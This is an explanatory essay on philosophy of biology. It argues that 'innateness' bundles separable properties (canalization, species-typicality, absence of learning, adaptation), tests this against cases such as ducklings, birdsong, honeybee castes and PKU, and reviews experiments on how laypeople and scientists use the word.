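# Innateness as several separable properties, and what that means for explanations by human nature

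## What do people mean when they call a trait innate?

People call a trait innate when they think it belongs to an organism's inborn nature and does not come from its experience or surroundings. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers use the word as a technical term, and everyone else uses it to describe talents, fears, tastes and vices. People have long disputed whether it names one property or several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan complained in 1895 that his colleagues held contradictory views of "instinct", the older word for an innate psychological trait. They disagreed about whether instincts were conscious, and about whether humans had the fewest of any animal or the most.

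Someone who says that fear of snakes is innate may mean one of several things. They may mean that the fear develops robustly, so that children come to have it whether they grow up in a city or a forest, with nervous parents or calm ones. They may mean that it is universal, or "species-typical" as biologists say, so that all or nearly all normal human beings have it. A psychologist is more likely to mean that nobody learns the fear, where learning is a psychological process that draws information from experience. An evolutionary biologist may mean that the fear is an adaptation, a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it in the past for some effect, in this case presumably preventing snakebites.

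Each reading requires different evidence. To test whether the fear is universal, researchers would count how many people have it. To test whether it is robust, they would compare children who grew up in different conditions, and to test whether it is learned, they would observe how it develops in a single child. Testing whether it is an adaptation would require evidence about the distant past. The fear could also be innate in one of these senses but not in others. If every child learned it from their parents, it would be universal and learned, and it could also be an adaptation if selection had favoured children who learned it quickly.

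People still expect these properties to occur together. In *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2012) describes the prototype of an innate trait as having all four. He worries that this expectation leads someone who has shown that a trait is an adaptation to call it innate for that reason, and then to conclude that people don't learn it. He thinks that inference is highly unreliable for human psychology.

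### Development, reaction norms and canalization

Development is the process by which a fertilised egg turns into an adult, and it continues long after birth. Genes take part in all of it, as do temperature, food, gravity, the chemistry of the womb, and later sights and sounds. Biologists call the genes that an individual carries its genotype, and the resulting traits its phenotype.

Genes do nothing by themselves but contribute to every trait, so no trait is "genetic" in the sense of needing genes alone, and all traits are "genetically influenced". It also makes no sense to ask how much of one person's height came from genes and how much from food. As the philosopher Elliott Sober argued, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, genes and food do not each contribute a separate number of inches.

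A genotype's reaction norm, though, describes how a trait would change if only the environment changed. It is a function from environments to trait values. For a genotype G, it is written P = f_G(E), where E is some feature of the environment, such as temperature, and P is the value of the trait. On a graph with E along the bottom, a flat line means that this feature makes no difference to the trait. If the lines for two genotypes are parallel, the difference between their trait values is the same in every environment. If the lines cross, which genotype has the higher value depends on the environment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that real reaction norms are unlikely to be parallel.

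A flat stretch in a reaction norm shows environmental invariance, which means that the trait develops in the same way across a stated range of environments, whatever the reason. We have to state the range because every trait is invariant over some range and variable over another. Mameli and Bateson (2006) illustrate this with human limbs in *Innateness and the sciences*. The form of a child's limbs does not, as far as anyone knows, depend on how much television the mother watches during pregnancy, but it does depend on whether she takes thalidomide, a drug that disrupts limb growth in the womb.

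Canalization is narrower. The biologist C. H. Waddington used the term for the capacity of development to reach a definite end result despite some variation in its starting point and in the conditions along the way. He pictured a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The deeper the valley, the harder one must shake the landscape to make the ball jump into the next. Mameli and Bateson prefer a stricter version, in which a trait is canalized only if an evolved mechanism protects its development against particular disturbances.

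A trait can be invariant without being canalized. Human bones and muscles develop under the same gravity everywhere on Earth, so gravity doesn't cause them to vary. But no mechanism evolved to protect them against weaker gravity, and someone who grew up on Mars would probably have different bones and muscles.

"Learned" is harder to define than any of these terms. Some theorists restrict learning to forming and testing hypotheses, others add conditioning, and others count any change in a brain network that comes about through the senses. Mameli and Bateson note that the same neural structure can count as unlearned on the first account and learned on the last. "Acquired" is broader still, since it covers things like scars that are not learned.

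### Heritability and presence at birth

Newspapers often report that a trait is "highly heritable", and readers take this to mean it is innate. Heritability is a statistic about differences within a population. In its broad form it is the ratio V_G / V_P, where V_P is the total variance of the trait and V_G is the part that comes from genetic differences. A value of 1 means all the variation comes from genetic differences, and 0 means none does.

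Nearly everyone would call having two legs innate, but it is not highly heritable. In a population where everybody has two legs, there is no variance to divide between genes and environment. If a few people have lost a leg in accidents, there is some variance, but none of it is genetic, so heritability is 0. Innateness therefore can't be the same thing as high heritability.

Heritability also describes a population in its circumstances, not any individual in it. A simplified version of Sober's corn example shows this. A breeder grows two strains under two fertilisers, and strain B grows five units taller than strain A under both. If the choice of fertiliser makes no difference, all the variation in height comes from the strains, and heritability is 1. If the breeder had planted only strain B and added a third fertiliser that stunts it, all the variation would come from the fertiliser, and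 heritability would be 0. Yet the strain B plants under the original fertilisers would have grown exactly as before. A trait can also be highly heritable even if every individual learns it, and high heritability does not show that a trait would be hard to change in conditions not yet measured.

Presence at birth does not work as a definition of innateness. Fetuses learn in the womb, so a newborn may already have learned traits. Many traits that people readily call innate also appear only later. Babies begin to smile in the fifth or sixth week, and sexual and parental behaviour appears in adulthood.

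### What Lehrman said the word left unexplained

The modern argument about innateness began with the study of animals. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen founded ethology, which treats behaviour as an evolved characteristic that biologists can compare across species, as they compare bones. In their early work they recognised innate behaviour by four marks: it has a constant form, it is typical of the species, it develops in animals raised alone, and it appears complete in animals that have had no chance to practise it. Their chief tool was the deprivation experiment, in which a researcher rears an animal with no chance to learn a behaviour, then presents the right stimulus to see whether the behaviour appears.

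In 1953 Daniel Lehrman, a student of the New York comparative psychologist T. C. Schneirla, published a critique of Lorenz's theory of instinct. Little of Lorenz's work was available in English, and Rosenblatt (1995), in *Daniel Sanford Lehrman*, recalls that Lehrman had to do his own translations. Browne, in *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, stresses that Lehrman agreed with Lorenz that inexperienced animals perform stereotyped, species-typical behaviour. Lehrman rejected the conclusion that the behaviour was therefore innate.

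One of his arguments was that depriving an animal of one kind of experience shows, at most, that the animal did not need that experience to develop the behaviour. An animal in isolation still has its own body, its own movements, and whatever reached it before birth or hatching, and any of these may affect how the behaviour develops. Tinbergen came to accept this, and by 1963 he was writing that such experiments can show only which features of the environment had no influence.

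The other argument was that calling a behaviour innate does not explain it. On this view, a behaviour develops in stages, each arising from the interaction between the organism as it then is and its surroundings, rather than unfolding from a hidden form in the egg or the genes. Explaining the behaviour means tracing those stages. A researcher who calls it innate has traced none of them and, worse, has suggested that there is nothing left to trace.

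Lorenz thought Lehrman had left something out too. A step-by-step account of how a behaviour develops may not explain why it suits the animal's way of life so well. That fit has to be explained by natural selection, and Lorenz later redefined "innate" in terms of it.

Much of the quarrel, then, arose because the two men used one word while asking different questions, one about development and the other about adaptation. Lehrman said something similar in 1970, when he wrote that the disagreement was not factual and that no crucial experiment could end it. Part of the quarrel was substantive, though, because the criticism of the deprivation experiment holds whatever "innate" means. Not every ethologist accepted that criticism. Kohn (2024), in *A Discussion on Instinct, Paris, 1954*, describes a meeting of the two camps a year after the critique, at which the German ethologist Otto Koehler still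 defended isolation as the way to identify what is innate.

### Griffiths's three strands, and a count of definitions

Half a century later, the philosopher of biology Paul Griffiths argued in *What is Innateness?* (2001) that the concept is irretrievably confused. He saw it as part of folk biology, the picture of living things that people form without scientific training, and in particular of the belief that each species has an inner essence that makes its members what they are.

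Griffiths separates three ideas that people shift between when they call a trait innate. Fixity means that the trait is hard to change. Evolving Thoughts' *Griffiths on human nature report*, a blogger's account of one of his talks, gives the example of trying to teach a dog to walk on two legs. Typicality means that most or all members of the species have the trait. Teleology means that the trait is for something, which Griffiths and his colleagues call "function" in later work.

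Fixity corresponds fairly well to robust development, and typicality to universality. Teleology is broader than adaptation, because someone can believe that a trait has a purpose without believing anything about natural selection. The theologian William Paley, for example, held that God had implanted the instincts of birds. None of the three is specifically about the absence of learning, which is a little surprising because psychologists usually oppose "innate" to "learned".

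He advises dropping the word and introducing new, neutral terms for the separate notions. He argues that a better definition would not help, because the folk concept would keep leading people back to the old inferences. The philosopher Fiona Cowie objects that vague concepts can still guide good research, citing the work on language that Noam Chomsky prompted. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the word useless, but it does not show that the research needed the word.

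Mameli and Bateson examined 26 definitions of innateness, grouped under six headings. They asked whether each definition is scientifically useful and how closely it matches the everyday concept.

| Family | Number | An example | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-acquisition and regular timing | 3 | Present at birth | Fetuses learn |
| Genetic influence | 9 | Genetically encoded | Genes code for proteins; nobody has shown that they code for traits in general |
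| Heritability | 1 | Highly heritable | The answer changes with the population |
| Absence of learning, and of evolved flexibility | 5 | Psychologically primitive (no psychological process explains how it arises) and normally developed | Where psychology ends is partly a matter of convention |
| Resistance to change | 4 | Canalized | Some learned traits seem to be canalized too |
| Typicality and adaptation | 4 | Species-typical | Whole species can share a learned trait |

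Three of the 26 proposed definitions of innateness fit no trait, and two fit every trait. Seven depend on unclear or contested notions, such as genetic information or normal development. Another three are inferior versions of other definitions on the list, and three more, including heritability, fail for other reasons.

Eight properties remain. A trait might appear reliably at a particular stage of life. Perhaps only environments foreign to the species' evolutionary past could produce an alternative to it. It might come neither from a mechanism that evolved to fit different traits to different environments nor from the effects of such foreign environments. Other adaptive features might depend on it for their development. Evolved mechanisms might protect its development, or they might protect it from change once it has developed. It might be typical of the species. Or it might be an adaptation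 that selection built from genetic variation.

The eight remaining definitions classify some traits differently. Phenylketonuria is a genetic disorder whose symptoms a special diet can prevent. It clearly meets the first three definitions, but it is neither species-typical nor an adaptation. The belief that water is a liquid also clearly meets three: a child would lack it only in an environment foreign to human evolution, it resists change, and it is species-typical. Only one definition clearly covers both cases. Mameli and Bateson judged how well the definitions match everyday usage from dictionaries and intuitions that seemed to them widespread, not from surveys, so those judgments are open to challenge, but the differences among the eight definitions do not depend on them.

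Researchers can confuse these properties even while distinguishing them. The visual system assumes that light comes from above, and uses this assumption to infer shape from shading. Colombo (2017), in *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate*, complains that people who call the assumption innate confuse whether it is rigid with whether it is psychologically primitive. On rigidity, he cites an experiment in which adults judged whether shaded shapes bulged or dented, while touch gave them evidence that the light was coming from the side. Their assumption then shifted towards the side, which Colombo takes as evidence against canalization. But the experiment shows that adults can revise the assumption. Evolved mechanisms could still have protected its development in childhood. He also cites studies of children, which are more relevant.

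### The three jobs of "human nature"

"Human nature" inherits the trouble, because people ask it to do three jobs.

One use of the idea of human nature is to classify beings as human or not. In the traditional view, every human being has an essence that nothing else has. Modern biology does not rely on such an essence. Members of a species vary, and the variation is not a departure from some true form, so someone who has never feared a snake is no less human.

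Another use is to describe what humans are like, which requires only a list of species-typical traits. Mameli and Bateson connect talk of a "universal human nature" with typicality. The list would include both the shape of the hand and the belief that water is a liquid, so a trait's presence on it doesn't show where the trait came from.

The third use of the concept of human nature is to explain why humans are as they are. Explanatory human nature is whatever causes the traits that humans typically share, and people who speak of an "evolved human nature" usually mean that natural selection produced it. The descriptive list of typical traits cannot explain those traits. If human nature is just what people typically do, then saying that people fear snakes because it is human nature adds nothing to saying that they typically fear snakes.

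Writers on instinct were making this mistake a century ago. In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained of an author who posited a "pugnacious instinct" and then inferred that war would always be necessary. Grouping brawls, feuds and wars under one name classifies behaviour without identifying a cause of any of them, let alone one that no change of circumstances could alter.

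## Do these properties come apart in real organisms?

Two definitions can differ in meaning and still pick out the same things, as "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" very nearly do. So we have to study real organisms to find out whether the properties associated with innateness occur separately. Four of these properties are being canalized, being species-typical, not being learned, and being an adaptation. Someone who knows that a trait has one of them may be tempted to infer each of the other three, which makes 12 possible inferences. "If it is an adaptation, it is not learned" and "if it is not learned, it is an adaptation" count separately because either could be false while the other is true.

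One trait that has the first property but not the second is enough to show that the first does not guarantee the second, though not how often inferring the second from the first would be wrong in practice.

### Ducklings that hear themselves

Soon after hatching, mallard ducklings follow their mother out of the nest when she calls. They prefer the mallard call to the calls of other species, even when researchers have incubated their eggs in isolation, so the preference looks innate by the ethologists' deprivation test. But the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings start calling before they hatch, and he wondered whether the preference depended on hearing those calls. According to the review *Developmental and dynamic systems*, the preference disappeared when he stopped embryos from calling. When he incubated muted embryos alone and played them a chicken's call, they came to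 prefer that call.

In *Development of species identification in ducklings*, Gottlieb (1982) worked out what a mallard embryo has to hear to develop the normal preference for its mother's call at its usual rate of about 3.7 notes a second. Ducklings showed this preference if they had heard the embryonic "contact call" at 4 notes a second, but hearing it at 2.1 or 5.8 notes a second had no more effect than silence. They could hear it before or after hatching, as long as Gottlieb then waited 48 hours to test them. When he tested them at 24 hours, they behaved as if they had heard nothing.

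He suspected that he had caused this delay by playing the call at a constant rate, which no real embryo hears. When he varied the rate between 2.1, 4 and 5.8 notes per second, the ducklings showed the preference at 24 hours. To develop it, they also had to hear the call's characteristic changes in pitch.

In 1991 Gottlieb reported that ducklings that had not heard the contact call could come to prefer another species' maternal call, while ducklings that had heard it did not. He concluded that hearing the call canalizes the preference. Here a normal experience helps buffer the preference against other experiences, a role people tend to assign to genes.

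It is hard to say whether the ducklings learn their preference, and the answer depends on how broadly one defines learning. Mameli and Bateson point out that the embryo's call differs from the mother's in many ways, and they class the experience as neither instruction nor mere support for growth. The call rates make it look more like instruction, since the one rate that worked on its own is close to the mother's.

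The ducklings are therefore a weak counterexample to any of the twelve inferences. They do support Lehrman's warning about deprivation experiments, because an isolated embryo still hears itself. But mallard courtship, an example cited by the philosopher of biology Ariew (1996), tends to develop even in birds that have had no opportunity to learn it.

### Learned adaptations

Birdsong is a clearer case. Young male zebra finches that live with their parents learn precise copies of their father's song, often down to the order of its elements, according to the overview *Vocal learning in animals and humans*. In many bird species every normal member learns the species' song by listening to others, so the song is both species-typical and learned. Biologists generally think that song evolved to attract mates and defend territory, which would make it an adaptation too.

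According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elliott Sober distinguished songbirds that produce their species' song even if reared in silence, those that need a tutor of their own species, and those that need to hear some song but can use any. A listener could not tell from an adult's normal song which kind of bird was singing.

Natural selection can produce a behaviour that each animal still has to learn. Mameli and Bateson explain how, using the osprey, a bird of prey that needs long practice to catch fish well. Suppose that ospreys once did not fish, and that a mutation made one of them able or inclined to learn. It ate better and left more offspring, who inherited the mutation and learned to fish too, until all ospreys fished. Later mutations that improved the learning could spread in the same way. This history is hypothetical, but it requires only ordinary natural selection.

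Learned traits can also be canalized. Many young birds learn to recognise their parents by imprinting, a rapid form of early learning, and the system has evolved so that later experience hardly disturbs what they have learned. This buffering protects the trait only after it has been learned. For a trait that is buffered while people are acquiring it, Mameli and Bateson cite the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues on theoretical rather than experimental grounds that people's skill at classifying living things is canalized even though it comes from their culture.

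### Castes, disorders and diet

In some turtle species, eggs above about 30 °C develop into females and cooler eggs into males. Food has a similar effect on female honeybees. The amount and quality of food a larva gets switches sets of genes on and off, which determines whether she becomes a queen or a worker. Fewer than one bee in ten gets the diet that makes a queen. The queen's reproductive behaviour is an adaptation that she does not have to learn, and Mameli and Bateson rate it as canalized "to some extent", yet most bees never show it.

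The caste itself is an adaptation whose development has to depend on one feature of the environment. Another example from the encyclopedia is the water flea *Daphnia pulex*, which grows defensive armour only if it detects chemical traces of predators while developing.

Some adaptations occur in only part of a species because of genetic differences. People with one copy of the sickle-cell variant resist malaria, while those with two copies have sickle-cell disease. The variant persists only because of that resistance, so the resistance is an adaptation, even though most people lack it.

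Phenylketonuria (PKU), a genetic disorder, is not learned, but it has none of the other three properties. People with PKU cannot properly process phenylalanine, a component of protein, and its build-up damages the brain unless they eat a low-phenylalanine diet from early on. The disorder is rare, and selection did not favour it. It is also not canalized, because no mechanism evolved to steer development towards it. Its effects appear reliably on an ordinary diet because the mutation disrupts normal processes, not because development is buffered.

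Most people would call a genetic disorder innate, which is a reason not to exclude disorders on the grounds that innateness concerns normal development. Anyone who excludes them on those grounds would also have to define "normal" without relying on a prior sense of what is innate.

Human skin is universal, unlearned and surely an adaptation, but as Shea notes, its normal structure depends on vitamin C in the diet. Unlike most other mammals, humans do not make the vitamin in their own bodies, so their skin is not protected against a diet that lacks it.

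### Everyone knows that water is wet

The philosopher Richard Samuels suggested that practically every human being acquires the belief that water is wet. Mallon and Weinberg (2006), in *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance*, use his example to ask how a trait can turn up everywhere without being innate. Following Ariew, they distinguish two explanations for why a trait is widespread. Its development may be insensitive to the conditions in which it occurs, or it may be sensitive to a condition that happens to be the same for everyone. The second explanation fits the belief about water, which children could easily fail to learn if they didn't all drink water, wash in it and spill it.

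Nobody has tested this by raising a child without water, so the example relies on common sense, though of a fairly uncontroversial kind. It shows that a trait can be species-typical without being unlearned or canalized. No special mechanism has to protect the belief, because everybody learns it from the same experience of water.

The cases can now go against the twelve inferences.

| If a trait is… | …is it also… | Counterexample | How good is it? |
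|---|---|---|---|
| Canalized | species-typical? | Queen bee's reproductive behaviour | Fair; canalized only "to some extent" |
| Canalized | not learned? | Birds' recognition of their parents | Good, if protecting a finished trait counts |
| Canalized | an adaptation? | None convincing | – |
| Species-typical | canalized? | Belief that water is wet | Good |
| Species-typical | not learned? | Learned birdsong; the belief about water | Strong |
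| Species-typical | an adaptation? | Perhaps the belief about water | Weak |
| Not learned | canalized? | PKU | Strong |
| Not learned | species-typical? | PKU; malaria resistance | Strong |
| Not learned | an adaptation? | PKU | Strong |
| An adaptation | canalized? | Skin, against lack of vitamin C; bee caste, against larval food | Good, for those disturbances |
| An adaptation | species-typical? | Malaria resistance; queen bee's behaviour | Strong |
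| An adaptation | not learned? | Birdsong; osprey fishing | Good; the learning is observed, the selection inferred |

Ten of the twelve inferences have at least one reasonably good counterexample. The inference from canalized to adaptation survives, perhaps partly because of what "canalized" means. Canalization requires evolved buffering, which usually exists because the outcome it protects is useful. A counterexample would be something like a useless by-product that development protects anyway. Mameli and Bateson scored nine traits on their surviving definitions. They rated the development of six as at least partly canalized, and all six also counted as adaptations.

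Some species-typical traits are surely not adaptations, but a documented example is hard to find. Mameli and Bateson describe the belief that water is a liquid, which is closely related to the water belief, as "possibly" an adaptation. They also mention that the human liking for rhythmic sounds could be a by-product of how selection shaped hearing, but only as a supposition. Ariew's example of the bacteria that people typically carry in their guts isn't a clear case either, since selection may well have favoured bodies that house them.

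### Invariant over what range?

Several entries in the table are true only for the particular disturbance they name, and a reaction norm shows why. Suppose we rate the health of a person's skin from 0 to 100, and for one genotype the rating depends on daily vitamin C intake as follows. The numbers are invented, and only the shape of the relationship matters.

| Vitamin C (mg a day) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
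|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness of skin | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In symbols, f_G(E) = 5E when E is below 20, and f_G(E) = 100 when E is 20 or more. Suppose everyone in a town gets between 40 and 160 mg of vitamin C. A researcher who studied only that town would find that fourfold variation in vitamin C made no difference to anyone's skin, and could correctly report that skin is invariant over that range. Without "over that range", the report would be false, because below 20 mg each milligram lost lowers the skin score by five points. No amount of data from the town would reveal that drop.

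The same table can yield almost any degree of invariance, depending on which environments we count. A common measure, set out by Mallon and Weinberg, is the proportion of relevant environments in which the trait develops. Normal skin, with a score of 100, develops at four of the seven intakes, or 57 per cent. If we drop the three lowest intakes, the figure rises to 100 per cent. If we instead add three more starvation diets to the original seven, it falls to 40 per cent.

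Gottlieb's duckling experiments give a few real points on a curve of another shape, with a peak in the middle. When he held the call rate constant, the normal preference developed at 4 notes a second but not at 2.1 or 5.8. A researcher who tested only silence and normal calling would have learned that the calls matter, but not that their rate does.

How invariant a trait is also depends on which environments are counted. Mallon and Weinberg imagine a child raised on orange juice who has never encountered water. That child would not believe that water is wet, so including this environment makes the belief a little less invariant, which is the result one might want. But if strange environments count, then so does a womb containing thalidomide, and having ten fingers also becomes less invariant. They see no principled way to include the orange-juice environment and exclude the thalidomide one,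 especially since thalidomide exposure really happened.

Anyone who claims that a trait is invariant also has to name the feature of the environment that varies. The song of the male brown-headed cowbird depends relatively little on the songs of other males, while the song sparrow's depends on them heavily. But courtship with females affects the cowbird's song more than it affects the songs of most sparrows. According to the encyclopedia, Paul Griffiths and Edouard Machery conclude that the two birds can't be ranked on a single scale. The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill has proposed that scientists name the environments every time they make a claim of invariance.

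### Is the rule what is really fixed?

Defenders of innateness have a good reply to the bee example. Every female larva has the same conditional rule, which is to become a queen on a rich diet and a worker on a poor one. Each outcome is found in only some bees, but they all share this reaction norm. Shea makes this point about adaptive polymorphisms, cases where a species has several forms, each suited to different circumstances. At what he calls the right "grain of analysis", selection favoured a developmental programme that responds to a cue. We should expect the physical basis of that programme to be fixed, at least across the environments in which it evolved.

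This approach works well for bees, turtles and water fleas. The rule is species-typical, unlearned and an adaptation, and very likely invariant over its evolved range. The approach also explains an intuition that Mameli and Bateson describe. People will call the mating behaviour of male and female turtles innate but deny that a turtle's sex is, because they picture each turtle as containing two ways of life, with the temperature of the egg determining which one develops.

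The reply also applies to learning. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, the psychologist Gary Marcus adopts the biologist Peter Marler's phrase "innately-guided learning". He gives the example of taste aversion, in which an animal that falls ill soon after tasting something avoids that taste for a long time. Marcus considers the mechanism that links the taste to the illness an innate adaptation. A young finch might likewise have an unlearned rule to copy the adult male it hears. The review *Origins of Knowledge* similarly interprets the duckling experiments as evidence of a hearing system tuned so that a little experience in the egg is enough.

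The finer description helps considerably, but most of the cases in the table remain. It removes the queen bee, the only counterexample to the inference from canalized to species-typical. Malaria resistance remains because people have or lack it due to differences in their genes, not because a shared rule met different conditions. PKU remains because selection never favoured a rule for producing it, and skin still has no buffer against a diet without vitamin C.

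There is no good reason to deny that a finch's song is an adaptation, even though the finch learns it. The defender can reply that the real adaptation is the finch's unlearned rule for learning, and that the song is merely what the rule produces. This reply is more tempting for birdsong than for the other cases, but a finch that had the rule and never heard a song would get no benefit from it. Likewise, the mutation in the osprey story spreads only because the birds that carry it catch fish. Selection acts through the finished behaviour, as Lehrman saw when he wrote that "nature selects for outcomes".

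Treating the rule as the trait also hides important differences. *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context* (Livnat 2017) describes the nesting routine of a sand wasp, which lays eggs in nests and stocks them with caterpillars. Learning helps her find her way around but plays no part in the routine. Once she has determined how much more food a nest needs, she goes on provisioning as before even if an experimenter removes the larva and the food. The wasp's rules and the finch's are both unlearned, so describing only the rules hides the fact that the finch's behaviour is learned and the wasp's is not. People usually want the word "innate" to mark that difference.

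Appealing to innate rules also risks triviality, because for anything an organism ever does, someone can write down a rule that its development obeyed. Mallon and Weinberg's example of something plainly learned is the belief that the number five bus goes to Parley's Way. Yet a person who holds that belief must have been the kind of organism that would acquire it under the right conditions. If any such rule counts, there is an innate rule behind every belief. Shea avoids this by counting only rules that selection favoured for responding as they do. A defender then needs evidence about the rule's history, which is harder to get than evidence that everybody has the rule.

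Even a rule for learning may come partly from other people. In experiments that Shea describes, a demonstrator used some unnecessary actions to get a reward out of a box. When the box was transparent, so that its workings were visible, chimpanzees skipped the unnecessary actions but children tended to copy them. Infants of 12 and 18 months mostly attend to the outcome, five-year-olds copy obviously irrelevant actions in many situations, and adults seem to do it even more. Shea allows that this tendency to copy may have evolved genetically, or perhaps culturally. If it evolved culturally, a finer description of how people learn reveals another learned adaptation, the tendency to copy.

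A conditional rule also predicts less than a fixed trait would. A beekeeper who knows the rule still has to know what a larva ate before saying what she will become. Prediction is harder still for people, because children now grow up in conditions that past selection could not have adapted them to. Mameli and Bateson raise this objection against evolutionary psychologists who infer what all normal people develop now from what was useful in the Pleistocene, when much of human evolution took place. A rule that produced the same outcome across Pleistocene childhoods may now produce outcomes that vary little with a child's surroundings or vary a lot, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the rule is an adaptation.

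## What do ordinary people and scientists infer from the word "innate"?

A trait that every member of a species has may still be learned. This is a problem only if people infer that a trait is unlearned because it is universal. Since the late 2000s, philosophers and psychologists have run experiments on how people use the word "innate". Most of these experiments give people a short description of a trait and ask how innate it is.

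### Birdsong, one feature at a time

Griffiths suspected that people call a trait innate when they think it comes from the inner essence of a species, and that they recognise such traits by fixity, typicality and teleology. Griffiths, Machery and Linquist tested this in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness* (2008) on people without training in biology. Participants read about a real bird, such as the alder flycatcher. The eight versions of the story varied whether a male's adult song depends on the songs he hears when young, whether all males sing the same song or different ones, and whether the song attracts mates and defends territory or has no real function, like the human appendix. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the song is innate.

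Because the features vary separately, the ratings can reveal how people combine them. If people thought an innate trait had to have all three features, ratings would stay low until all three were present. If each feature counts by itself, the average rating should follow a simple sum:

rating = a + b₁F + b₂T + b₃P

F, T and P stand for fixity, typicality and purpose. Each is 1 if the story includes the feature and 0 if it doesn't. On this model, hearing that all males sing the same song adds b₂ to the rating whether or not the song is fixed.

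*The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry* (Samuels, 2016) reviews three studies that used stories of this kind. Fixity and typicality each raised the ratings independently, with fixity mattering more. Purpose had little effect, and no significant effect in two of the three studies. So people become readier to call a song innate when they learn that it is typical, even if they have heard nothing about how it develops.

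These results call for caution for two reasons. In one of the studies, all three features together explained only 16 per cent of the variation in participants' ratings. The stories also described fixity very narrowly. A song was "fixed" if it did not depend on the songs the bird had heard, which is close to saying that the bird had not learned it from other birds. Participants who cared only about learning would therefore have given much the same answers as those who cared about fixity in general.

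In 2011 Linquist, Machery, Griffiths and Stotz repeated the task with the phrase "in its DNA" in place of "innate". The three features now explained 46 per cent of the variation, and purpose predicted the answers better than typicality did. Linquist and his colleagues suggested that both phrases draw on the same folk idea and that the more colloquial phrase elicits it better. Samuels objects that this does not explain why the importance of purpose changed. He suspects that popular science books have led many people to connect DNA with natural selection, in which case "in its DNA" would express a separate, partly scientific notion. That seems at least as likely, and if he is right, the result is weak evidence about what people mean by "innate".

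### Learning and moral value

Psychologists assume that a learned trait is not innate. Knobe and Samuels (2013), in *Thinking like a scientist*, asked whether other people do too. They gave 60 Yale students a story about flycatchers that can navigate by the sun after about four hours in direct sunlight. Half the students read that the birds need the sunlight to learn how the sun's position relates to the time of day, and the other half read that they need it to activate a brain region. Both groups read that virtually all flycatchers get enough sunlight and develop the ability.

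The average innateness rating was 4.7 for the learning story and 5.1 for the brain story, and the difference was not significant. This is only weak evidence that learning has no effect on the ratings, because with about 30 people per story and answers this spread out, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of less than about one point.

Moral value did affect innateness ratings. In one story, a baby with a rare genetic condition will develop unusual mental traits if it drinks its mother's milk in its first two weeks, but not if it drinks an expensive formula. The parents choose breast milk. The average innateness rating was 4.7 when the result was extraordinary mathematical ability and 3.3 when it was a serious disability.

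To rule out the possibility that people simply think abilities are more often innate than disabilities, Knobe and Samuels wrote another story about an unnamed "Trait X". In one version, children develop the trait as long as their parents sometimes treat them decently, and in the other, as long as their parents sometimes treat them badly. In both versions, nearly all parents do so and nearly everyone has the trait. The ratings were 4.6 for decent treatment and 2.7 for bad treatment. Only 20 students took part, but the gap was large.

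According to a lecture notice, *Talk*, by Bauer (2026), Knobe now holds that people's idea of what is normal is part of how they understand innateness. That would fit Trait X if "normal" partly means "as things should be". It can't just mean "common", because both kinds of treatment were equally common in the stories.

### Do scientists use the word differently?

Knobe and Samuels then put all three pairs of stories online. Of the 6,549 people who finished the questionnaire, 1,506 described themselves as researchers, including 435 biologists, 350 psychologists and 158 linguists. Some participants read only one story from each pair. Others read both, with the differing words underlined, and said whether the difference mattered to whether the trait was innate.

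The table gives the gap between the average ratings of the two stories in each pair, calculated from the averages that Samuels reports.

| Difference between the stories | One story: non-researchers | One story: researchers | Both stories: non-researchers | Both stories: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rather than disability | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Decent rather than bad treatment | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
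| Brain activation rather than learning | 0.47 | −0.12 | 1.18 | 1.06 |

When researchers saw one story at a time, moral value influenced their judgments of innateness, much as it did other people's. They also rated the learned skill no less innate than the unlearned one, which is surprising because their fields supposedly treat "learned" and "innate" as opposites. When participants saw both stories, the moral effects shrank and the effect of learning grew to more than a point in both groups.

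Knobe and Samuels considered three explanations for how scientists come to use the word as they do. Training might replace the folk concept, but then researchers should have ignored moral value even when they saw only one story. Training might instead add a second, scientific concept. In that case only researchers should have changed their answers in the scientific direction, but non-researchers changed theirs just as much. The remaining explanation, which they call filtering, is that scientists keep the folk concept but, on reflection, reject judgments that conflict with a principle they accept, such as that moral value is irrelevant. People without training can do this too.

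Participants who saw the underlined words probably weren't just responding to pressure to find a difference, since that should have widened all three gaps, and two of them shrank. A more serious limit is that the filtering achieved little in absolute terms. Even with both stories in front of them, researchers gave the learned skill an average of 4.13, just above the midpoint of the scale. Many of them evidently did not think that the matter was settled by the skill being learned.

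Machery, Griffiths, Linquist and Stotz reanalysed these data in 2019, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their findings. Psychologists, linguists and biologists did not differ significantly in how they judged the stories, but biologists ranked the concept as less important to their own field than the other two groups did. Machery and his colleagues take these results to support what they call the attractor hypothesis, that researchers keep returning to the everyday concept however carefully they redefine "innate". The samples from single disciplines were fairly small, however, so the analysis could have missed differences between fields. The flycatcher stories may also have been more familiar to biologists than to linguists.

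### Knowledge in the mind, emotions in the body

The birdsong stories all concerned the same kind of trait. The psychologist Iris Berent suspected that people find innate knowledge especially hard to believe in, so she varied the kind of trait. *People's Intuitions About Innateness* (Berent, Platt and Sandoboe, 2019) reports eight experiments with participants recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually 20 to a group.

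In the first experiment, participants rated 80 human traits from 1 to 7 on how likely someone on a desert island would be to show each one without a chance to learn it from others. Half were cognitive traits, which involved knowledge or thought, such as having a concept of a person, and the rest were emotions or movements. Emotions and movements averaged 5.65 and cognitive traits 4.44. Traits that a separate group more often classed as "thinking" tended to get lower ratings (r = −0.68). The second experiment used 32 infant traits, with sensations in place of emotions, and found a similar gap. Sensations and movements averaged 4.67 and cognitive traits 3.54.

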